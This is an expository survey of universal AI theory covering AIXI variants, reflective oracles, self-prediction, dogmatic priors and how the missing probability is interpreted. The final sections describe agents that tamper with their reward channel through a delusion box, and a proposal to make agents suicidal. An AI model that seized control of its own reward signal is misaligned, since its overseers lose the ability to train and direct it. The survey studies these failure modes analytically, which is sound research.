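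The result changes if we normalise M by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised distribution learns every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. In any infinite history, the probability it gives to the correct percept converges to 1.

Together, these results show that M's probability for the wrong reward goes to zero in the copying environment, so the remaining error is missing probability. If we read this missing probability as the chance of death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter do, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a substantial probability to dying on the next step, though nothing in its environment is dangerous.

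Wyeth and Hutter leave open how joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. The adversary's sequence cannot be computable, but joint AIXI's actions are probably not computable either, so this doesn't rule out joint AIXI choosing such a sequence. They also doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness. Even for deterministic environments, they prove only that the predictions are right in the limit, whereas Solomonoff bounded the total error.

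### An agent that learns its own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent that predicts its own actions for a more practical reason, to avoid repeating work. AIXI searches the whole tree of future actions and percepts, then starts again after the next percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero waste less effort because they train a network to predict the moves that the search selects. The new agent, Self-AIXI, goes further by searching only over its next action and predicting all the later ones.

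Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is the usual ξ over environments. The other, ζ (zeta), is a mixture over policies, and it gives more weight to policies that have predicted the agent's past actions well. The rule is

take the action a with the highest Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the expected value, under ξ, of taking a now and then behaving as ζ predicts.

If ζ initially gives every action equal probability, Self-AIXI picks the action that would be best if its later actions were random. This action is at least as good as what ζ predicted the agent would do. The action becomes part of the history, and ζ gives more weight to policies that would have chosen it. As ζ learns to predict these small improvements, the agent can choose its next action using better predictions of what it will do later.

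Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value under ξ goes to zero. They also compared simple approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

The proof makes two important assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ, but Catt and colleagues don't construct a class for which this is true. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it would do after actions it doesn't take. The agent's loss is the value it gives up compared with the best policy. For each history, the expected loss after the worst next action must be at most a certain multiple of the expected loss after the agent's own next action. With a discount factor of 0.9, that multiple has to be below about 1.11. Catt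 and colleagues conjecture that the agent meets this condition except in exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. His counterexample is an agent that would like to move to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water, it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice in the water, so it jumps. Self-AIXI has to predict its choice. If it thinks it is equally likely to swim or sink, jumping is worth only 0.5, so it stays. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would swim every time.

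### Players who predict each other

Self-prediction raises a technical problem that also comes up when agents predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. Each player needs to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other predicts about them.

Suppose both players are AIXI. No program computes AIXI's choices, so neither player has a hypothesis that behaves like its opponent. Adding the matcher's strategy to the opponent's hypotheses doesn't help, because the opponent's best strategy may then change to one that the matcher's hypotheses don't include. Adding that strategy to the matcher's hypotheses may change the matcher's best strategy, and so on without end.

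Economists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For more than twenty years, only small classes were known to work, and several impossibility theorems suggested that a large one might not exist.

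Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, make a large class possible. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. One can ask it whether the probability that a machine prints a given symbol is greater than some number p. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. An oracle that only determines which ordinary programs halt would not be enough, because a player who consults it is no longer an ordinary program.

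Allowing the oracle to answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2 prevents a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine is more likely than not to print α. The machine prints β if the answer is yes and α if it is no, so any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints α with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

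The oracle also helps with two problems that came up earlier. It has to answer as if the probabilities of all the possible symbols added up to one, so it shares out any missing probability. Ties between actions were one reason that AIXI's exact choices were so hard to compute. Here, an agent can build a machine that prints α with probability

½ · (1 + V(α) − V(β)),

where V(α) and V(β) are the values of two actions, and ask whether this is more than 1/2. If α is better, the oracle answers yes, and if β is better, it answers no. If they are tied, it may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

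Wyeth and colleagues use these tools to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. They prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In matching pennies, such players end up choosing each side of the coin about half the time if they care almost only about the next reward.

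This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. The agent takes the better action if there is one, so the players can only randomise if the actions have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that this would almost never happen if the payoffs were changed by tiny random amounts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle determines how to distribute the missing probability of machines that never produce an output, and can therefore make the values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the random play depend on details of the oracle that real players would have no reason to share.

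Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for games whose rules the players don't know. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it explore more than AIXI would. The probability that each player's policy comes within ε of the best response to the others then converges to 1. The result holds for any computable game, even if the players don't know at the start that there are other players. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and with one of these the strategies are too, so an ordinary program's guesses can converge to them.

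Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle, because there are many reflective oracles and they can give different answers about machines that never produce an output. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, since its model of itself and its model of the world can use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's policy can then be among the policies it considers, which provides the policy class that Catt's proof needed. The swimmer's problem remains, since an agent can have a good hypothesis about itself but not jump because it gives that hypothesis too little weight.

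### When self-doubt is justified

Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with joint AIXI's single distribution over actions and percepts. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, takes the action with the highest expected total reward, given the history and that action. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one action ahead and predicts its later actions.

Predicting its own actions is useful to an agent when something interferes with them. Suppose a robot has to clean up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room flips bits in its memory. Doing its job in that room is worth 1, misbehaving there is worth 0, and staying outside is worth 0.5. In the room, the robot misbehaves 70 per cent of the time. AIXI would keep going in, because it always plans to do the job and values entering as if it will follow that plan. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its own record that entering is worth only 0.3, so it stays outside.

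The robot makes the same calculation as the swimmer, weighing a sure thing against a risk that depends on its own later choices. The robot is right to distrust itself and the swimmer is wrong to do so, but the formula can't distinguish the two cases until the agent has some experience of how it acts. Wyeth thinks some trade-off is unavoidable, because an agent that assumes it will carry out its plans can't allow for interference.

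Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust solves the swimmer's problem. He set out to prove that an agent's policy comes within ε of optimal if the agent gives a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it will keep following its own rule. He later added a note that the proof is broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

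With a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether an agent has one distribution over the whole history, like joint AIXI, or separate ones for actions and percepts, like Self-AIXI. Wyeth shows that each kind of distribution gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn, at least approximately, that its actions and its environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not. Without the oracle, M has no such guarantee, as the copying environment showed.

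### Playing against a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about "universes", where a universe is a single rule that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe may also contain other agents that make predictions about this agent.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. For any fixed probability that the copy cooperates, defecting earns one point more, so defecting is the better choice under the usual theory. But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, and thinks the two choices will match with probability 9/10. It then expects 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 points from cooperating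 and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. It does so whenever the probability of a match is above 3/4.

The universal distribution gives some support to this kind of reasoning. A program for a universe with two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than a program with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This connection comes from the structure of programs, but it affects the agent's choice only through the probabilities. The proof doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to reach 3/4 in any given game.

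Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, play converges to within a small margin of what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Under further conditions, its beliefs about similarity are correct. To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove the existence of an alternative, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can include agents that use the same predictor.

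The evidence from an agent's own choice can become unreliable once the agent is nearly certain what it will do. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that both it and its copy will cooperate. The remaining 0.1 per cent belongs to a hypothesis under which the agent malfunctions and defects while its copy cooperates. Given that it defects, the agent is sure that its copy cooperates, so it expects 3 points from defecting and only 2 from cooperating. It therefore defects, because it was so confident of cooperating that the malfunction was the only case of defection it considered. Meulemans and colleagues require every history to have a positive probability, which avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make the answer sensible. Wyeth lists as an open problem what happens when learning pushes the probability of an action very close to zero.

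### Predicting the reward directly

All the agents described so far predict percepts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent doesn't have to. Their agent, AIQI, has no distribution over environments or policies. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted total of its rewards over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M, where M is a whole number. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

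The agent only learns the return for a given step once H steps have passed. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and use N predictors that take turns. When a predictor's turn comes, all the earlier returns in its version of the history are complete.

Kim and Lee prove that if the predictors contain a grain of truth, then with probability one, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value from its current history. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, it is enough for the agent to act at random once in 1,000 steps, predict its rewards over the next 66 steps, round to thousandths, and insert a return every 104 steps. In general environments, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard for every ε below 1/4.

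Kim and Lee show that random actions also help Self-AIXI. If it sometimes acts at random, the same kind of proof works without assuming that it is sensible off-policy, though the proof still requires a grain of truth. For example, the swimmer will eventually jump in by accident, and over many such accidents it learns that it swims.

However, the best possible value from the current history is a lenient standard when the environment has traps. An agent that has fallen into one counts as optimal because no action would earn it more reward. If an environment always offers two actions and one is fatal, an agent that picks at random once in 1,000 steps will die after about 2,000 steps on average, even if it never chooses the fatal action deliberately. Catt and colleagues rejected similar standards for Self-AIXI partly because agents that meet them are certain to die.

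Random actions also weaken the case for cooperating with a copy. When one copy defects at random, the other usually cooperates, so the record shows that defecting earns 3 points. If the copies cannot retaliate, AIQI would learn to defect. This agrees with Kim and Lee's proof that several AIQI agents together converge to within ε of a Nash equilibrium.

AIQI's predictions also combine what the world does with what the agent does next. If it learned from the record of somebody who chose to sink every time they jumped into the water, it would predict a low return for jumping. AIXI could use the same record to learn how water works and then plan to swim. Kim and Lee prove more generally that when another policy produced the history, AIQI may fail to learn good behaviour even though some policy could. A complete list of AIQI's predictions would give the values it assigns to its actions but not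 what it expects to see.

### Computing power and self-modification

None of these results applies to an agent with limited computing power. Reflective oracles can at best be approximated in the limit, and the approximation may take arbitrarily long. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation, and the main one, of AIXI variants that use these oracles. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable. An agent that can already do every calculation it needs would gain nothing from a faster processor. Wyeth makes a similar point about calculators and scratch paper, which a real agent uses because it can't do everything in its head.

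A distribution over actions can represent some kinds of self-modification. If pressing a button replaces the agent's program, self-reflective AIXI can in principle predict what the new program will do and how much reward will follow. Wyeth's analysis of interference also covers situations in which the agent's choice no longer affects what happens. But the distribution only includes the new program's actions and the percepts that follow, so it leaves out the program's memory use and running time unless these affect the percepts.

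The proposals also differ in how well they account for a change to the agent's program. When a Meulemans agent plans fully, it replaces its predictions about itself with the policy it is considering, so, like AIXI, it assumes that it will carry out the plan. AIQI could learn that its returns drop after it presses the button, but the optimality theorem assumes that AIQI keeps choosing its actions by its own rule.

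Wyeth no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can deal with limited computation directly, though he thinks studying approximations might help. He worries that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power could be a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computable world has limited computing power. One could study what happens as the limit rises, but the answer might depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than the world's.

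## Whether the universal distribution settles what the agent does

Even if an agent could calculate every value in AIXI's rule, its behaviour would not be fixed, because there are many universal distributions. Each universal machine gives its own weights to the programs, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify which machine to use. It also doesn't specify how to interpret the missing probability when some programs stop producing output. Either choice can change what the agent does.

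### Changing the machine in a prediction problem

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. Take two universal machines, U and V. Because V is universal, it can run any program written for U once it has read a fixed translator, called a compiler. If the compiler is c bits long, the shortest program for a string x on V is at most c bits longer than the shortest one on U:

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

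The same is true in the other direction, with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem, and it is useful because c is the same for every x. Switching from U to V therefore raises Solomonoff induction's limit of K mistakes on a deterministic sequence by at most c. With a 500-bit compiler, the limit rises by at most 500 mistakes over the infinite future.

That doesn't help someone who will only ever make 400 predictions. The problem is much worse for agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

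The difference arises because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent that turns left never finds out what would have happened if it had turned right. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but AIXI may keep a false belief about an action for as long as it doesn't take that action. The weights from an unlucky choice of machine can give AIXI many such beliefs.

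### A machine on which every action is equally good

For an agent whose goal depends only on its first m rewards, Leike and Hutter build a machine that makes all policies equally good. Each of the first m bits on the machine's input tape determines whether the machine changes the corresponding action. If the third bit is a 1, for example, the machine swaps the agent's third action for the other one, and if the bit is a 0, it leaves the action alone. It then runs the rest of the tape as an ordinary program, which receives the resulting actions.

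The bits on the tape are random, so each action has an even chance of being swapped. In the three-program example, a reward had probability 5/8 after L and 3/8 after R. With the new machine and a lifetime of one step, the probability is 1/2 · 5/8 + 1/2 · 3/8 = 1/2 after either action. The same averaging applies to any number of steps, so the agent's actions have no effect on its expected reward.

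Leike and Hutter call the result the indifference prior. On this machine, we cannot work out what AIXI will do even from a complete list of its predictions and values. Its actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties, which its definition leaves open. Describing an agent by its predictions and plans therefore leaves a gap, though only an odd machine makes the gap this large. Every program on the machine is longer than m bits, and an agent with a longer life would need a different machine.

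### A prior that punishes disobedience

The more worrying construction works for agents with an unlimited future, and it produces no ties. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any universal distribution ξ. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0, and it continues to do so forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They then mix the two:

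ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The mixture ξ′ still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is as much a universal distribution as ξ is. They call it the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to whatever policy someone has built into it.

With ε = 1/10, the initial weights of ν and ξ are 1/2 and 1/20, a ratio of 10 to 1. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.2 under ξ. It is then worth 0.2 under ν too, because ν copies ξ for an obedient agent. If AIXI moves, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so moving is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore does nothing, even if moving would in fact earn it a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

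As long as AIXI does nothing, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so experience never changes the 10 to 1 ratio. A single reward after a disobedient action would refute ν, but AIXI would have to take that action to see the reward, and it calculates that the attempt isn't worth the risk. A similar threat kept AIXI from pressing a button in the discussion of malign priors, but Leike and Hutter prove that a threat of this kind exists for every computable policy.

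AIXI can depart from the policy only if it comes to expect a reward of ε or less from following it, since it then has little reward to lose. We can make ε as small as we like. Leike and Hutter use this to show that for every computable policy, there is a universal distribution with which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy earns, in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the same holds for uncomputable policies, because a finite table can list all the actions such a policy needs.

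A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simple tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that sometimes pays.

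In the prediction task, the threat no longer deters an agent that cares only about its next reward once the agent has learned that π is about to guess wrong, because it then expects no reward from obeying. A more patient agent keeps obeying π for the sake of later rewards.

These theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that a programmer who picked an ordinary machine would get a bad one. Leike and Hutter describe their machines as unnatural. The theorems do show that knowing AIXI uses a universal distribution is not enough to predict what it will do. Two agents can follow AIXI's rule exactly, with the same rewards and history, and take different actions because they use different machines.

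### Two ways of calling AIXI the best

Hutter proved that AIXI meets one standard that doesn't depend on the machine, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

If Left, Right and Trap are the only environments, this standard rules out some policies. "Always L" has values of 1, 0 and 1/2 in them, respectively. Trying L first and then adapting has values of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so "always L" is not Pareto optimal.

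But the set of all computable environments also includes one in which the first L gives no reward, after which the agent gets 1 forever if it repeats L and 0 forever if it switches to R. There, "always L" does better than the adaptive policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy, and any rival that does better somewhere, there is a computable environment in which the policy does better than the rival. The two policies must choose different actions after some history, so we can write an environment that reproduces this history and then rewards the action our policy takes and punishes every other. The environment only needs a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy isn't. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments, so being Pareto optimal doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

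Legg-Hutter intelligence, the measure that Legg defended against the lookup table, does distinguish between policies. Its symbol is Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), and it is the average value of a policy over all environments, weighted by the universal distribution:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), where the sum runs over all environments ν.

The weighted totals for the three-program agent were small examples of such scores. Trying L first and then adapting scored 11/16, the highest. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the agent and the test use the same machine, because Υ is then what it maximises.

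We can make AIXI fail by changing the test. We add an environment with weight 0.99 in which taking L first leads to a reward of 0 forever and taking R first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and we scale the three old weights to a hundredth of their previous values. The policy that tries L first now scores about 0.007, and every policy that starts with R scores at least 0.99. We can also keep the test the same and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, which brings its score as close to the minimum as we like. On a suitable machine, the policy of doing nothing is within any chosen margin of the highest possible intelligence.

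Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This is a serious problem for Legg's position, because the ranking depends on weights that facts about performance don't determine.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, had already conceded before these results that there is no canonical universal machine. It argued that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would still score well on any machine if it could train on samples before the test. Training might refute a simple threat of hell if somebody made the agent disobey during it. But in a slightly longer program, the threat could apply only from the start of the test, and earlier training would provide no evidence against it. For the limited algorithms that people can run, Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine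 to matter, though perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible. The results on dogmatic priors don't rule out such a test, because its designer can avoid absurd machines.

### Looking for a natural machine

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would let us rule out contrived machines. Markus Müller made an attempt in 2010 that Leike and Hutter call "remarkable but unsuccessful". He considered hopping at random from one universal machine to another, with a jump more likely when the compiler between the two is short. If the share of time spent at each machine settled in the long run, those shares would rank the machines without favouring any at the start. Müller found that no such stable distribution exists.

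Another proposal is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and some ordinary machine U. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because every program on that machine has more than m bits. It works less well against dogmatic priors, because the compilers can be short in both directions. Running U on the dogmatic machine takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 1/10. In the other direction, the compiler only has to describe U, ε and π, and π has a very short description if the policy is to do nothing. Leike also points out that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of U.

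*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) suggests using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it, which doesn't depend on a preferred programming language. However, calculating the weights would require detailed knowledge of physics, and AIXI is supposed to learn how its world works from experience.

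According to the same paper, Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of his theory, because a learner's existing knowledge enters through the choice of machine. This view is attractive for prediction, because data will eventually correct a poor choice. It doesn't help with a dogmatic agent, which never collects the data that would correct the choice.

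### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. Because AIXI discounts later rewards, it has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows very much, so it relies heavily on its initial weights. A designer can instead make the agent explore even when it calculates that exploring would lower its expected reward.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally acts like AIXI. At intervals it calculates how much it could expect to learn if learning were its only goal, measured by the expected fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If this amount is above a threshold, the agent pursues information for a while and then returns to pursuing reward. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time.

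In the example with odds of 10 to 1, the uncertainty about whether hell exists is about 0.44 bits, and one disobedient action could remove all of it. BayesExp will disobey once its threshold is low enough. Each time Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, it has a 1 in 11 chance of picking one without this threat, so it will soon disobey too.

Both agents are weakly asymptotically optimal on every reference machine. This means that in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not meet this standard. No policy can meet the stronger standard, which requires the gap itself to go to zero, in all computable environments.

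Exploration is risky because the threat might be real. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If disobedience does lead to hell, the agent gets a reward of 0 forever and still meets the standard, just as AIQI still counts as optimal after falling into a trap. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that this is a good standard, and they leave finding a better one as an open problem.

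Exploring agents may also do worse in practice, even where exploring isn't dangerous. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of several agents in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent could sense only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One hidden tile gave a reward of 100 three times out of four, while other steps gave −1 and bumping into a wall gave −10. Each agent planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures, and the scores were averages over 50 runs.

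Thompson sampling did much worse than the approximation of AIXI. It would guess where the reward was, go there and wait, and if its guess was more than six steps away, it couldn't plan a route. When both agents planned ten steps ahead and had a tenth of a second for each decision, the difference was smaller, because Thompson sampling takes less computation.

These results show how much a Bayesian agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses. The approximation of AIXI explored more and earned significantly more when it had to learn the layout of the maze than when it knew the layout and only had to find the reward. It had more reason to keep looking because it knew less at the start. The results don't contradict the theorem, which is about an unlimited future and exact planning. They also don't test dogmatic priors, since none of the hypotheses contained a hell.

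Aslanides and colleagues also tested agents that seek only information and ignore reward. One of them passed the reward tile early on and had explored more than 90 per cent of a maze after 440 steps. Two simpler versions, which seek observations to which they assign low probability, can get stuck watching a source of random noise. Because these agents ignore reward, people can't get them to do a job by offering rewards or threatening to take them away.

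A milder option is to restrict the environments instead of changing the agent. Suppose the latest observation contains everything relevant, the agent can always get from any situation to any other, and it looks further ahead as time passes. Then a Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible value. A dogmatic prior can't prevent this because the set of hypotheses no longer contains a hell. But the restriction also removes the traps that made AIXI more interesting than textbook reinforcement learning.

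### What the missing probability means

Choosing a machine fixes ξ, but its probabilities still add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter propose treating the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. Under this interpretation, death counts as a reward of 0, so agents with rewards between 0 and 1 avoid it and agents with rewards between −1 and 0 seek it.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. If the probabilities add up to one, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every plan by 1. If they add up to less than one, the subtraction only affects rewards that the agent lives to receive. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 at every step and another ends the agent's life. Their values are 0.6 and 0. After the subtraction they are −0.4 and 0, so the agent chooses to die. If the environment instead contained an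 explicit state of death with its own reward, that reward would also fall, from 0 to −1, and the agent would choose to live.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. Such an agent would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, and might do so before it could make itself superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

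However, the missing probability may have nothing to do with death. The universal distribution includes programs that stop producing output, but only because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. In the three-program example, the missing 1/8 came from a codeword that no program used. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance instead. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent doesn't know what that hypothesis implies about the future and should not act as if it does.

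Under this reading, ξ stands for a whole set of probability distributions, which Wyeth and Hutter call a credal set. It contains every proper distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each of these shares out the missing part in a different way. The agent values a plan by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. Mathematically, this is a Choquet integral, which for non-negative rewards is

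∫ P(total reward ≥ b) db, taken over all levels b from 0 upwards,

where P is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees, however the missing part turns out. For an ordinary probability distribution, the formula gives the usual expected value.

One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows how much can depend on this. An agent has two actions, called 1 and 2, and its reward is equal to the number of the action. Each time it takes action 2, half of the remaining probability disappears. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Let V be the value of always taking action 2. With probability 1/2, the agent receives a first reward of 2, which contributes 1 after discounting, followed by a future worth V/2. The other half is missing, so

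V = ½ · (1 + V/2) + ½ · (whatever the missing half is worth).

If the missing half means death, it is worth 0, and V is 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 at every step, so the missing half is worth 1 and V is 4/3. One could also follow Solomonoff and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which makes V 2.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better plan |
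|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Always action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Always action 2 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 1 | 2 | Always action 2 |

In all three rows, the agent starts with the same semimeasure and the same rewards, but it takes different actions.

For standard AIXI, the death and ignorance readings give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds whenever rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst that can follow is then a reward of 0 at every step, which is also the value of death. The two readings give different values when rewards lie between −1 and 0. An agent that assumes the worst expects −1 forever from the missing part, so actions that lead there no longer attract it. In the earlier choice between −0.4 and death, it would compare −0.4 with −1 and choose to live. Subtracting a constant from every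 reward once again makes no difference to the agent's choices.

This seems to me an advantage of the ignorance reading, because it would be odd if whether an agent tries to survive depended on where its designers put the zero on a scale. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest that a well-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might be better, but nobody has found one yet. And if the danger is real, an agent that has rescaled away its chance of death will take risks it should avoid.

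Wyeth and Hutter originally wanted to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward, which makes the question harder to avoid. Under the death reading, designers must specify how good every history is if it stops at any given point. Under the ignorance reading, they only need to value histories that go on forever. Either way, some goals leave the agent with no best plan. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, and pressing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that events in the distant future make very little difference to a history's total value.

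### What would settle the choice

A principled way to choose the machine would select one universal distribution from the family. The principle would have to explain why a threat of hell deserves little weight without appealing to another machine that already gives it little weight. A rule for the missing probability would also be needed, because the machine determines how much is missing but not what value to assign it. The agent would still need a way to break ties. Until these choices are settled, anyone who describes AIXI by its predictions and plans has to list the actual probabilities and values, since the name of the theory doesn't determine them.

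The alternative is a guarantee that holds on every machine, like the one for prediction, but AIXI can't have one that it will eventually act well in every computable environment. Suppose that doing nothing actually gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and moving would give 1. On a suitable dogmatic machine, AIXI does nothing forever. Any agent that does better on that machine must sometimes take an action it believes is worse than doing nothing, and if its beliefs are right, no later action will matter.

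## What the description shows about agents that can tamper with their reward

AIXI maximises the rewards in its percepts, but something in the world has to send those rewards. If a supervisor types them on a keyboard, an agent that gets control of the keyboard can give itself the maximum reward without doing any work. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Nobody can run AIXI to check this, so we have to derive the answer, which makes the question a good test of whether predictions and plan values are enough to work out what an agent will do.

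### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) put a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world. The box can change each observation before the agent receives it. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action for the world and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. If the agent programs it to report a reward of 1, the agent gets 1 at every step, whatever happens in the world.

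Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan in the same way as AIXI but value different things.

The reward-maximising agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5.

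The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. If the goal takes ten steps to reach in the world and the box can fake it in two, the agent uses the box when P is above 2^(2−10), or 1/256. The prediction-seeking agent receives utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce observations that are easy to predict.

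Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It seeks observations that rule out as many environment programs as possible, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are not full proofs.

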